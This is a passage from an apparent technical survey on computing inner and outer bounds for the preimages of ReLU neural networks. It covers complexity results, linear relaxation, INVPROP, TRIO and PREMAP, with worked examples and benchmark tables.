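The region defined by the order constraints x1 ≤ x2 ≤ … ≤ x21 has volume 1/21!, or about 2 × 10^−20. The staged algorithm can estimate this volume to within a few per cent, while uniform sampling would need around 10^20 samples to find one point in the region.

The first algorithm of this kind, by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, took on the order of d^23 steps. Bringmann and Friedrich (2008), in *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects*, describe the improvements that reduced this to d^4, and newer methods need roughly d^3 for sets that are not too elongated. An algorithm that can only test whether points belong to the set must use randomness, because no deterministic algorithm of that kind can approximate the volume to within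 even a modest exponential factor.

Most preimages are unions of convex pieces. Pieces from different linear regions overlap only at their edges, so their estimated volumes can be added. When pieces overlap more than this, adding their volumes counts the shared parts more than once. Bringmann and Friedrich solve this by picking a piece with probability proportional to its volume, drawing a random point from it and estimating how many other pieces contain that point. The running time grows only linearly with the number of pieces, although computing the exact volume of a union is #P-hard even for axis-parallel boxes.

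However, a preimage can have exponentially many pieces. In the small-cube construction, each piece is trivial to measure, but finding even one is NP-hard. So for general networks, the obstacle to estimating a preimage's volume is finding its pieces rather than measuring them.

*Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) describes ttc, a tool for logical formulas about linear inequalities, where the same obstacle arises. It represents a formula's solutions as overlapping polytopes, and in the worst case both the number of polytopes and the time to find them are exponential. Yet ttc solved 1,112 of 1,131 benchmark problems, compared with 145 for the best earlier tool. In one case, allowing overlaps reduced the number of polytopes from 20,595 to seven.

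The guarantees behind such tools are weaker in practice than in theory. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, note that ttc stops its random walks after a fixed number of steps because the number required by the theory is prohibitively large. The samples are then only approximately uniform, and small errors can add up. For example, 200 convex bodies might share a large core, while each also has its own small "petal" containing 1% of its volume. A sampler that never draws a point from a petal is only slightly wrong about each body. But the petals together are about twice as large as the core, so an estimate based on these samples can miss about two thirds of the union. Banerjee and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids such failures by requiring nearly uniform density at almost every point, and its running time is still linear in the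 number of bodies.

### A fixed number of inputs

The #P-hardness proofs for ReLU networks use one input for each variable in a formula, so the number of inputs grows with the formula. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proved that if the number of inputs is fixed, yes/no verification of a network with one hidden layer takes time polynomial in the number of neurons. With n neurons and d inputs, the neurons' hyperplanes divide the input space into only about n^d regions, and each region can be checked with linear programs.

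Froese and colleagues extend this to deeper networks by listing the regions layer by layer. With L hidden layers of n neurons each, the listing takes n^(L·d) time multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network's description. The list gives the exact preimage, and the preimage's exact volume can also be computed in polynomial time, because a polytope in a fixed number of dimensions can be cut into polynomially many simplices.

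A polynomial bound can still be very large. For the VCAS networks, with 21 neurons in one layer and three varying inputs, the bound n^(L·d) is 9,261. For an ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, it is 50^30, or about 10^51. Trained networks usually have far fewer regions than this bound allows, but the guarantee is of no practical use for ACAS Xu.

Ideally, the number of inputs d would affect the running time only through a separate factor, as in 2^d·n³, with the same power of n for every d. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, verification is not fixed-parameter tractable, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

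Their proof starts from the clique problem. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the question is whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The network has one input per colour, and the value of each input selects a node:

1. Give every node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.
2. For each colour, add a function of that colour's input that rises to 1 at the numbers of its nodes and is 0 away from them. Three ReLU neurons make one such spike.
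3. For each pair of colours, add a function of the sum of their two inputs that rises to 1 at the sums belonging to edges.
4. Add up all these functions to get the output.

Suppose a graph has two colours, with nodes 1 and 2 in red, nodes 4 and 8 in blue, and a single edge between 2 and 4. The input (2, 4) scores 1 for each node and 1 for the edge, whose endpoints sum to 6, so the output is 3. The input (1, 4) scores 2, because no edge has endpoints that sum to 5. With k colours, the output can reach k + k(k − 1)/2 exactly when the graph contains the required clique, and otherwise it stays at least 1 lower.

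A network with only k inputs can therefore encode a search for k nodes that are all connected to each other. If the exponential time hypothesis holds (3-SAT with n variables cannot be solved in 2^(o(n)) time), the exponent in the running time of this search cannot grow more slowly than k. Listing the regions is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case, though an algorithm that takes, for example, n^(d/2) steps might still exist. Computing the full preimage is at least as hard, since it also answers the yes/no question.

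Fixing the number of inputs alone is not enough, because the single-input networks described earlier are NP-hard to verify when their depth can grow.

Another option is to fix the number of neurons that can switch on or off within the domain. With k such neurons, there are at most 2^k activation patterns, and a linear program can check each one. Every pattern contributes one convex piece, so the staged algorithm can also estimate the total volume to within a relative error. Computing the exact volume remains #P-hard even for k = 0, because it is already hard for the single linear unit, which has no such neurons.

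| What stays fixed | Finding a violation | Exact volume | Volume with relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| number of layers and inputs | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| number of inputs only | NP-hard | at least NP-hard | NP-hard |
| number of neurons that can switch | polynomial | #P-hard | polynomial with randomness |

### Networks designed for easy preimages

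Designers can also avoid the problem by choosing a model with simple preimages. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. The inputs with outputs of at most g then form a single convex set, but such a network cannot represent a preimage of this kind with two separate pieces.

TRIO, which Hess and Feuerriegel introduced in September 2026, allows several pieces. It computes

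F(x) = min over r = 1, …, Q of [β_r + φ_r(d_r(x))],

where

d_r(x) = √((x − c_r)ᵀ A_r (x − c_r)).

Each of the Q components computes the distance d_r from its centre c_r. The positive definite matrix A_r stretches this distance differently in different directions, so points at equal distance form an ellipsoid. The function φ_r, which can be a neural network, turns the distance into an output. It must be continuous, start at φ_r(0) = 0 and increase strictly and without limit. The number β_r is the component's lowest output. Ordinary training fits all the parameters.

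The main theorem describes the preimage of all outputs up to a chosen level g:

{x : F(x) ≤ g} = union of the ellipsoids {x : d_r(x) ≤ φ_r⁻¹(g − β_r)} over all r with β_r ≤ g.

A minimum is at most g exactly when at least one of its terms is. Since φ_r is strictly increasing, the term β_r + φ_r(d_r(x)) is at most g exactly when d_r(x) is at most the radius φ_r⁻¹(g − β_r). φ_r affects the preimage only through this radius, however complicated φ_r is, and a one-dimensional search can find the radius.

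For example, suppose there is one input and the two components are x² and 1 + 2·|x − 4|. For g = 2, the radii are √2 and 1/2, so the preimage consists of the intervals from −1.41 to 1.41 and from 3.5 to 4.5. Changing g requires no retraining. For g = 1/2, the second component contributes no points, so the preimage is the interval from −0.71 to 0.71.

The hardness of approximating volume to within a relative error also doesn't apply to a union of ellipsoids. It is easy to test whether a point lies in an ellipsoid, compute the ellipsoid's volume and draw a random point from it, so Bringmann and Friedrich's algorithm can estimate the union's volume in time linear in Q, provided the ellipsoids lie within the input domain.

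Hess and Feuerriegel use "exact" to refer to the preimage of the learned predictor F, not of the true function that F imitates. If F is wrong about an input, the ellipsoids are wrong about it too. In a two-dimensional test with separate, non-convex pieces, they compared TRIO with PREMAP2, which computes inner bounds for ordinary networks. The overlap in the table is the area shared by the computed and true sets, divided by the area of their union.

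| Method | Refinement budget | Overlap with the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 on an ordinary network | 64 | 0.42 | 7.4 s |
| PREMAP2 on an ordinary network | 512 | 0.77 | 54 s |
| PREMAP2 on an ordinary network | 2,048 | 0.80 | 228 s |
| TRIO | none needed | 0.96 | 0.01 s |

The two methods solve different problems, however. PREMAP2 analyses an existing network and returns a set guaranteed to lie inside that network's preimage. TRIO replaces the network, so it cannot certify a controller already in use.

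Hess and Feuerriegel also prove that TRIO can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain to within any ε > 0. The inputs with F(x) ≤ g then include every input whose true output is at most g, and none whose true output exceeds g + ε. But this may take a very large number of components. For functions with limited slope, the error in their construction shrinks in proportion to Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of components and d is the number of inputs. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many components, which is four times as many with two inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten.

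There is also no fast, general way to convert ReLU networks into TRIO predictors unless P = NP. Reversing the sign of the clique network above turns the search for its largest output into a search for its smallest. If the centres lie in the domain, the smallest output of a TRIO predictor is its smallest β_r. We could therefore use a conversion accurate to within 0.4 to determine whether the graph contains the clique.

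## Bounding a preimage with linear relaxation

Exact methods treat each ReLU as two cases, on and off, so the number of combined cases can double with each ReLU. Linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. The network's output then lies between two linear functions of the input. One gives a polytope inside the preimage, and the other gives a polytope that contains it. Computing them takes only a few passes through the network, regardless of the number of activation patterns, but the polytopes may fit the preimage loosely.

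### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, z), and z stays between the limits l and u for every input in the region under study. If l ≥ 0, the neuron simply returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The lower bound holds for positive z because a is at most 1, and for negative z because a·z is then at most 0. The upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this line between those points. The gap between them is largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). Tighter limits reduce this gap, and halving both l and u halves it.

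In the two-neuron example, the ReLU inputs are z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2. Both range from −1 to 1 on the unit square, so both neurons are unstable. The line (z + 1)/2 bounds each ReLU from above and exceeds it by up to 1/2.

### From single neurons to the whole network

Backward propagation combines these lines into a linear function below the network's output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, plus a constant.
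2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. Substitute the affine formula for each z. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

For a linear function above the output, step 2 uses the opposite lines.

The lines depend on l and u, so these limits must be computed first. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes the usual recursion, which treats each hidden neuron's z as the network's output and propagates it back to the inputs. Over a box, a linear function is smallest when every input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and every input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit, and largest when these are reversed. The resulting limits are exact for the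 first layer. In later layers they can be too wide because errors from earlier lines carry over, and wide limits make the next lines even looser.

Call the two final functions L(x) and U(x), so that L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x) throughout the domain. As Zhang and colleagues show, they bound the preimage of y ≥ 0 on both sides:

- If L(x) ≥ 0, then y ≥ 0. The inputs with L(x) ≥ 0 are an under-approximation.
- If y ≥ 0, then U(x) ≥ 0. The inputs with U(x) ≥ 0 are an over-approximation.

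An output set with several linear conditions gives one such pair of functions per condition, and each polytope is the intersection of the corresponding half-spaces with the domain. In Zhang and colleagues' parking task, the first lot is the square from 0 to 1 in both coordinates, and the network should prefer it to the second lot when x1 is below 1. For this comparison they obtain

L(x) = −4.12·x1 + x2 + 2.98 and U(x) = −12.23·x1 − x2 + 15.18.

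Along the lot's edge, as x2 increases from 0 to 1, the inner bound's boundary moves from x1 = 0.72 to 0.97 and the outer bound's from x1 = 1.24 to 1.16. The true boundary lies between them.

### Choosing the slopes

In the two-neuron example, both output weights are positive, so the lower function uses both lower lines:

L(x) = a1(x1 + x2 − 1) + a2(x1 − x2) − 1/2.

Every choice of slopes from 0 to 1 gives a valid under-approximation, but the sizes differ greatly.

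| a1 | a2 | L(x) | Inputs with L(x) ≥ 0 | Coverage | Minimum of L on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2·x1 − 3/2 | strip with x1 ≥ 3/4 | 80% | −3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | x1 + x2 − 3/2 | triangle at the top right | 40% | −3/2 |
| 0 | 1 | x1 − x2 − 1/2 | triangle at the bottom right | 40% | −3/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | x1 − 1 | right-hand edge only | 0% | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 | none | 0% | −1/2 |

No other slopes cover more than the 80% in the first row.

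As the last column shows, slopes that suit a yes/no verifier can be wrong for approximating a preimage. To prove y ≥ 0 everywhere, a verifier needs the highest possible lower bound on the minimum of y. Slopes of 0 and 0 are ideal for this because they give −1/2, the true minimum. But they also give an empty under-approximation, while the slopes with the best coverage give a much looser bound on the minimum.

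Zhang and colleagues therefore choose slopes by volume. They draw sample points from the region and count how many fall in the polytope. A plain count changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so they replace it with a smooth version. With a single output condition, they maximise the average of

σ(L(x)) = 1/(1 + exp(−L(x)))

over the sample points. With several conditions, L becomes a smooth approximation of the smallest of the lower functions. The samples affect only which slopes the method picks. The guarantee does not depend on them, because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound.

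A union of under-approximations is also an under-approximation, and the first three rows of the table together cover the entire preimage. This works because the example has one hidden layer and positive output weights, so y equals the largest of the lower functions at every input. With n neurons, the union could need up to 2^n slope combinations, as many as there are activation patterns. The approach also doesn't work for negative output weights, because they require the upper line, whose slope is fixed.

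### Why the outer bound is the whole square

The upper function in the example is

U(x) = (z1 + 1)/2 + (z2 + 1)/2 − 1/2 = x1.

Since x1 is never negative on the unit square, the over-approximation is the whole square. The relaxation therefore excludes no inputs, and the error rate is 68.75%.

The linear function x1 − 1/2 is a better upper bound on y. It equals y at all four corners of the square and, because y is convex, is at least y everywhere else in the square. It would give the outer bound x1 ≥ 1/2, which is the preimage's convex hull.

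The relaxation misses this function because it bounds each neuron separately, so it cannot account for the fact that the two neurons are never both at the ends of their ranges, where the lines are exact. At every corner of the square, one of the two neurons has z = 0, where its upper line is 1/2 too high.

The limits are also wider than necessary, because they cover every input in the square and an outer bound only has to hold on the preimage. There, z1 and z2 range only from −1/2 to 1. With these limits, the upper function would be 4·x1/3 − 1/2, and the outer bound would shrink to x1 ≥ 3/8. To find such limits, a method has to use the output condition while bounding the hidden neurons.

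### Symbolic interpolation

*Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) presented an early logic-based method for computing guaranteed bounds on a preimage. Like the exact layer-by-layer method, it worked backwards one layer at a time, but it simplified the set at every layer.

The simplification uses Craig interpolants. If two logical formulas A and B cannot both be true, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only variables that A and B share. For an outer bound, A describes the layer inputs that lead into the set already computed for the next layer, and B lists hidden values from sampled network inputs whose outputs lie outside the output set. The interpolant is usually much simpler than A. It contains everything in A, and excluding the sampled points keeps it from growing too large.

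On a small classifier with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons, this produced an outer bound of five polytopes and an inner bound of two. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, each bound took less than five minutes to compute. The outer bound on the inputs for "push left" consisted of only two half-spaces. Dathathri and colleagues replaced the network with a controller based on this bound, and the new controller also achieved the perfect score of 200.

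Unlike a single relaxation, an interpolant can be a union of several pieces. However, the algorithm must repeatedly check that the interpolant contains A, and each check is a verification problem for the layer. In tests with up to four hidden layers of 20 neurons, Dathathri and colleagues found that running time grew almost linearly with depth but exponentially with width.

### INVPROP

Kotha and colleagues combine the output condition with linear relaxation in INVPROP (inverse propagation), which computes outer bounds. They choose a direction c and look for the smallest value of cᵀx in the preimage:

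minimise cᵀx subject to x in C and f(x) in O.

If m is the minimum of cᵀx over the preimage, every point in the preimage satisfies cᵀx ≥ m. The boundary of this half-space is a cutting plane, since it cuts away inputs that cannot belong to the preimage. A smaller number than m gives a looser but still valid half-space, so a lower bound on the minimum is enough. Intersecting the half-spaces for all directions c would give exactly the convex hull of the preimage, while a finite set of directions gives a polytope that contains the hull. A bounding box needs only two directions per input coordinate.

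Finding m exactly is a mixed-integer program and NP-hard. Relaxing each unstable ReLU turns it into a linear program, but solving one linear program for every limit of every neuron takes too long. INVPROP uses the Lagrangian dual instead, which moves the output condition into the quantity to be minimised. Write the condition as Hf(x) + d ≤ 0 and let γ be a vector of nonnegative weights. For every input in the preimage, γᵀ(Hf(x) + d) is at most zero, so

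cᵀx ≥ cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d).

The right-hand side no longer involves a condition on the outputs, so backward propagation can bound it from below over the whole domain. This gives an explicit formula in γ and the slopes. Gradient ascent improves γ and the slopes, and it can stop at any time because every γ ≥ 0 and all slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound. With γ = 0, the term for the output condition disappears and the formula reduces to ordinary bound propagation.

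The same formula can tighten the limits of a hidden neuron if its z, or −z for the upper limit, takes the place of cᵀx. A neuron's limits now depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so one pass is not enough:

1. Compute initial limits for all neurons by ordinary forward propagation.
2. Go from the last hidden layer back to the inputs, and tighten the lower and upper limits of every neuron using the output condition and the best limits found so far.
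3. Use the new limits to compute a bound on cᵀx for every chosen direction c.
4. Return to step 2 until the bounds stop improving.

Kotha and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, x + 1) for x between −2 and 2. The output must lie between 1 and 1.02, which happens only for inputs from 0 to 0.01, but ordinary propagation leaves the first neuron's limits at −2 and 2.

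In the first round, the two upper lines add up to 5(x + 2)/4, which is at least 1 only if x ≥ −1.2. The lower lines with slope 1 add up to 2x + 1, which is at most 1.02 only if x ≤ 0.01. These new limits on x give tighter lines for the next round.

| Round | Lower limit on x | Upper limit on x |
|---|---|---|
| start | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.014 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.004 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.002 | 0.01 |

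After the second round, the second neuron is always on and no longer needs a relaxation. Each later round roughly halves the remaining error.

The loop does not tighten any bounds in the two-neuron example. For the direction that bounds x1 from below, the right-hand side of the dual inequality is x1 − γ·y, which is at least (1 − γ)·x1 because y ≤ x1. Its minimum over the square is 0 if γ is at most 1, and negative otherwise, so the best bound is the already known x1 ≥ 0. Other directions give no improvement either, because the upper function x1 is nonnegative everywhere and the relaxed output condition therefore excludes no point of the square. For the same reason, the condition leaves both neurons' limits at −1 and 1, and further rounds start from the same limits. The condition begins to tighten these limits only after the square is split.

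INVPROP provides only outer bounds. Its tightened limits may not hold for inputs outside the preimage. This is acceptable for an outer bound, which only has to contain the preimage. But an inner bound must exclude every input outside the preimage, so its lower function must be valid there too. The complement of an outer bound on the inputs outside the preimage is an inner bound, but usually not a convex one.

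### A faster use of output conditions

Kotha and colleagues say that the work of tightening the bounds on every neuron grows with the square of the network's depth, compared with linear growth for ordinary verification. To reduce this work, they suggest using the output condition only in layers near the output.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses linear bounds that a verifier has already computed. To prove y ≥ 0, a verifier computes a linear lower bound L(x) on y. Any violating input must satisfy L(x) < 0, so the verifier can discard the rest of the domain. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs, using one short formula per coordinate. The new box is an outer bound on the preimage of the violating outputs. For example, if the remaining inputs in the unit square satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 3/2, the new box has both x1 and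 x2 between 1/2 and 1.

The verifier then recalculates the neurons' limits over the smaller box without propagating through the network again. In one example, this took 0.3 seconds instead of 10. "Complete clipping" gives tighter limits by minimising each neuron's linear bound subject to L(x) ≤ 0. With one such constraint, the dual has a single variable, like γ in INVPROP, and sorting at most one candidate value per input finds the exact optimum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one variable at a time. It was about 880 times faster than a commercial linear programming solver stopped after 10 iterations, with similar accuracy.

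Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems the verifier had to examine by 96% on one benchmark and by 79% on ACAS Xu. On a third benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but almost doubled the verifier's running time.

### Control and out-of-distribution experiments

Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator, a system whose state consists of a position and a velocity. The unsafe states have a position between 4.5 and 5 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. They used INVPROP to bound the states from which the system, under a neural controller, reaches an unsafe state in one to ten steps. For ten steps, copies of the controller and the dynamics form one network of 21 layers. INVPROP bounds the preimage of the original unsafe set under this whole network, because using the outer bound from one step as the target for the next would let errors accumulate.

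The second test concerned out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike the training data. A classifier with two-dimensional inputs had one output for each of two ordinary classes and a third for unfamiliar inputs. The preimage was the set of inputs that the network classified as familiar, so an outer bound could show whether any of them lay far from the training data. The condition for being familiar involves the larger of the two ordinary class outputs, which an additional ReLU layer can compute.

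Both tests used 40 directions spaced evenly around the circle. The volume ratio below is the outer bound's volume divided by the preimage's volume, estimated from a million samples.

| Task | Method | Splits the domain | Volume ratio | Error rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReBreach-LP | yes | 4,021 | 99.98% | 42.9 s |
| Double integrator | INVPROP | no | 1.46 | 32% | 17.9 s |
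| Out-of-distribution | mixed-integer program | no | 1.47 | 32% | 1,562 s |
| Out-of-distribution | INVPROP | no | 4.39 | 77% | 3.8 s |
| Out-of-distribution | INVPROP | yes, into four | 1.14 | 12% | 12.0 s |

ReBreach-LP, an earlier method based on linear programming, does not use the output condition to tighten the limits on hidden neurons. Its bounds became looser with every step back. Much of INVPROP's advantage comes from tightening these limits repeatedly. Ten steps back, the repeated tightening reduced the total width of one hidden layer's limits by a factor of about 100 and the volume of the outer bound by a factor of about 10,000.

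A larger control test used a model of a quadrotor drone with six state variables. Kotha and colleagues bounded only the three position coordinates, which takes six directions. ReBreach-LP divided the target set into 15,625 parts and returned a box of volume 0.064 in 662 seconds. INVPROP returned a box of volume 0.0000249 in 214 seconds without any division. Kotha and colleagues describe this box as 257 times smaller, but their figures give about 2,570. INVPROP's box is much better than the earlier one, but they do not report the volume of the true preimage, so we cannot tell how close the box is to optimal.

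The output condition also helps with yes/no questions. To prove that no small change to an image alters its classification, a verifier can add the condition that the classification is wrong and use it to tighten the neurons' limits. Of 116 difficult instances for an object detector with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN alone proved 48 within five minutes each. With INVPROP in the last two hidden layers, it also proved six that had timed out.

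The out-of-distribution results separate the error caused by the relaxation from the error caused by enclosing a nonconvex preimage in a single convex polytope. The mixed-integer program computes every cutting plane exactly, so its ratio of 1.47 is probably close to that of the convex hull. Even perfect cutting planes would therefore leave an error rate of about 32%. Without splitting, INVPROP had a ratio of 4.39, three times as large because of the relaxation, but ran about 400 times faster. Bounding each quarter of the domain separately reduced both errors, and the union of the four polytopes was tighter than the exact method's single polytope.

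## Tightening the bounds by splitting inputs and neurons

Splitting the domain into regions reduces both errors of a single linear relaxation. The bounds on the neurons are tighter on a smaller region, and a union of polytopes can be non-convex, so it can fit a non-convex preimage more closely.

Zhang and colleagues' PREMAP framework automates the splitting for inner and outer bounds. Like a yes/no verifier, it uses branch and bound, splitting a region into parts and bounding each part separately. PREMAP chooses splits that improve the volume, whereas a verifier chooses splits that improve the bound at the worst input.

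### The PREMAP loop

PREMAP starts with the whole input domain as its only region and computes one polytope there by linear relaxation. It then repeats five steps:

1. Estimate each new region's gap, which is the difference in volume between its polytope and its part of the preimage.
2. Take the region with the largest gap.
3. Cut it in two, either at the midpoint of one input's range or where one unstable neuron switches.
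4. Compute a polytope for each part. Optimise the slopes of the lower lines and, after a neuron split, some extra multipliers, so that an inner bound becomes as large as possible or an outer bound as small as possible.
5. Estimate the total volume. Stop if it has reached the target or if the rounds have run out.

For an inner bound, PREMAP draws N uniform points from a region R and estimates the gap as

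vol(R) × (points in the preimage − points in the polytope) / N.

For an outer bound, the two counts are swapped. The target is a percentage of the preimage's estimated volume, such as 90% for an inner bound or 110% for an outer bound.

The user can stop the loop at any time and still have a valid bound. Each inner polytope lies inside the preimage, so their union does too. The regions always cover the whole domain, so the outer polytopes together contain the whole preimage. As with the choice of slopes, a bad sample can waste effort but cannot make a bound invalid.

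Zhang and colleagues also prove that an inner bound's volume never falls from one round to the next. On a smaller region the neurons' limits are at least as tight, so the upper lines are no higher. A lower line a·z stays the same unless the neuron becomes always on or always off, in which case the neuron's exact output, which is at least a·z, replaces it. But the proof doesn't cover the sampled optimisation. If the new slopes suit the sample but not the region, the volume can fall in that round.

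### Splitting the small example

On the undivided unit square, the best inner bound for the two-neuron example is the strip x1 ≥ 3/4, with 80% coverage, and the outer bound is the whole square. If PREMAP splits on the first neuron, the line x1 + x2 = 1 cuts the square into two triangles.

Above this line the neuron is on, so h1 is exactly x1 + x2 − 1. Only h2 still needs a relaxation, and with slope 1 for its lower line the bounds on y are

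L = 2·x1 − 3/2 and U = (3·x1 + x2)/2 − 1.

Below the line h1 is zero, and the bounds are

L = x1 − x2 − 1/2 and U = (x1 − x2)/2.

The inner bound now has area 7/32 above the line and 1/16 below it, for a total of 9/32, or 90% of the preimage. It misses only half of the top prong. The outer bound has area 5/12 above the line and 1/4 below it, for a total of 2/3, so its error rate falls from 68.75% to 53.1%.

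The inner bound's remaining gap is 1/32 in the upper triangle and zero in the lower one, so PREMAP would split the upper triangle on the second neuron. This split makes the inner bound exact, with three polytopes and an area of 5/16.

The outer bound needs one more split. Its gap is 1/6 above the line and 3/16 below it, so the lower triangle is split first, which reduces the area to 23/48. Splitting the upper triangle then gives the exact area, 5/16. Sampling error could easily reverse the order of these two splits, but not change the final result.

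Cutting the inputs instead gives weaker bounds here.

| Regions | Inner coverage | Outer area |
|---|---|---|
| the whole square | 80% | 1 |
| two halves, cut at x1 = 1/2 | 80% | 3/4 |
| four quarter squares | 80% | 5/12 |
| two triangles, split on h1 | 90% | 2/3 |
| four triangles, split on both neurons | 100% | 5/16 |

The input splits shrink the outer bound but do not improve the inner one, because the lower line a·z does not depend on the neuron's limits. That line stays just as loose until the boxes become smaller still.

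### Inputs or neurons

The example favours neuron splitting because it has only two neurons to split. In a controller with 128 neurons, a single input split can make many neurons stable at once, while a neuron split is guaranteed to stabilise only one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two on controllers that balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and steer an aircraft towards its leader (the "Dubins rejoin" task). Each controller has two hidden layers, with 64 neurons per layer in the first two tasks and 256 in the third. They aimed for an inner bound with 75% coverage.

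| Controller | Inputs | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, neuron splits | Time, input splits | Time, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 8 | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

Input splitting needed fewer polytopes on the lunar lander but was slower, because PREMAP tries a cut on every input before choosing one. It computes polytopes for both halves of each candidate cut and keeps the cut with the best score.

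The first version of PREMAP scored a cut by the volume of the resulting polytopes. In early rounds an inner polytope is often empty, so every cut scored zero and the scores gave no basis for choosing between them. The current version uses the same smooth score as the slope optimisation. This score also rewards a cut that moves the polytope's sides closer to the sampled points. For inner bounds on the controllers, the change reduced the number of polytopes by 44% and the time by 51% on average. The reductions for outer bounds were about the same.

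With many inputs, cutting them one at a time achieves almost nothing. Over a box, the ReLU input of a first-layer neuron has a range of width

|w1|·(width of input 1) + … + |wd|·(width of input d),

where w1 to wd are the neuron's weights. If all the weights and widths are equal, halving one input narrows this range by a fraction 1/(2d). That is 25% for two inputs but only 0.06% for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image. Halving every pixel's range once would produce 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236. Even choosing a single cut would require bounds on 1,568 boxes.

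Splitting a neuron completely removes its relaxation error, regardless of the number of inputs, so PREMAP splits neurons when the inputs are images. It picks the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly between on and off.

Splitting on a first-layer neuron divides the region along a hyperplane, so both parts are polytopes. In later layers, the boundary between a neuron being on and off can bend, so "this neuron is on" is no longer a linear condition. PREMAP replaces this boundary with a plane. According to Zhang and colleagues, any linear function between the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's z can define the plane.

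Such a plane keeps the polytopes disjoint, but it does not alone guarantee that they lie inside the preimage. On the off side, the output bound is computed with the neuron's output set to zero. Suppose that y = 0.1 − max(0, z) near an input where z = 0.3 and the dividing function is negative. The off-side bound gives y = 0.1, but the true output is −0.2, so the inner bound would include an input outside the preimage. A strict inner bound must require the lower bound on z to be at least zero on the on side and the upper bound to be at most zero on the off side, which leaves out the strip between them.

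### Using the split to tighten other bounds

A neuron split also restricts which inputs remain in the region, and this can tighten bounds beyond those on the split neuron. Solving linear programs to exploit the restriction would take too long, so PREMAP uses multipliers, as α,β-CROWN does. On the side where z ≤ 0, it adds β·z to the lower bound on the output at that neuron's layer, for some β ≥ 0. On the side where z ≥ 0, it subtracts β·z. Neither change can raise the lower bound on its side of the split, so the bound remains valid.

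The extra term lowers the bound directly, but it can still improve the final bound through its effect on earlier layers. It changes the coefficients that backward propagation passes to those layers, which can cancel some of the relaxation error there. A first-layer neuron has no earlier layers, so the multipliers don't improve the bound in the two-neuron example.

The multipliers made a large difference on a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. Zhang and colleagues let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by up to r and looked for an inner bound on the images that the network still classifies correctly. The target was again 75%.

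| r | Coverage without multipliers | Coverage with them | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 75.2% | 75.6% | 131 s | 29 s |
| 0.08 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 306 s | 218 s |
| 0.09 | 16.5% | 75.1% | 507 s | 366 s |

For outer bounds, the best multipliers were almost always close to zero, so they added a little time and no precision.

### PREMAP on aircraft advice and control

On the VCAS networks, where the exact method took an average of 6,363 seconds and returned 131 polytopes, PREMAP reached 90.8% coverage with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds. It also computed an outer bound 4.1% larger than the preimage with a single polytope in about one second. For one of the harder advisories, the outer bound needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

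Larger input domains require more splits. For the Dubins rejoin controller, tripling the range of one input increased the number of polytopes in the inner bound from 211 to 677 and the time from 183 seconds to 590. The outer bounds needed only 20 and 43 polytopes, because an outer polytope can reuse the sides of its region, whereas an inner polytope has to exclude every input in the region that might not belong to the preimage.

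Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with a newer version of INVPROP that can compute both kinds of bound. INVPROP uses the output condition to tighten the neurons' limits, but does not choose its splits by volume. On the cart-pole controller, INVPROP took 225 seconds and 196 polytopes to compute an outer bound with ratio 1.12. PREMAP stopped at a looser ratio of 1.24 after 6 seconds, with 8 polytopes. On Dubins rejoin, PREMAP did better on every measure. Its inner bound covered 76.5% after 13 seconds, while INVPROP's covered 44.1% after 361 seconds. Good splits seem to matter more than tight limits on these tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

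### Proved containment, estimated volume

The linear bounds prove that a polytope lies inside the preimage, but PREMAP uses random points to measure the volumes of both, so the coverage figures above are estimates.

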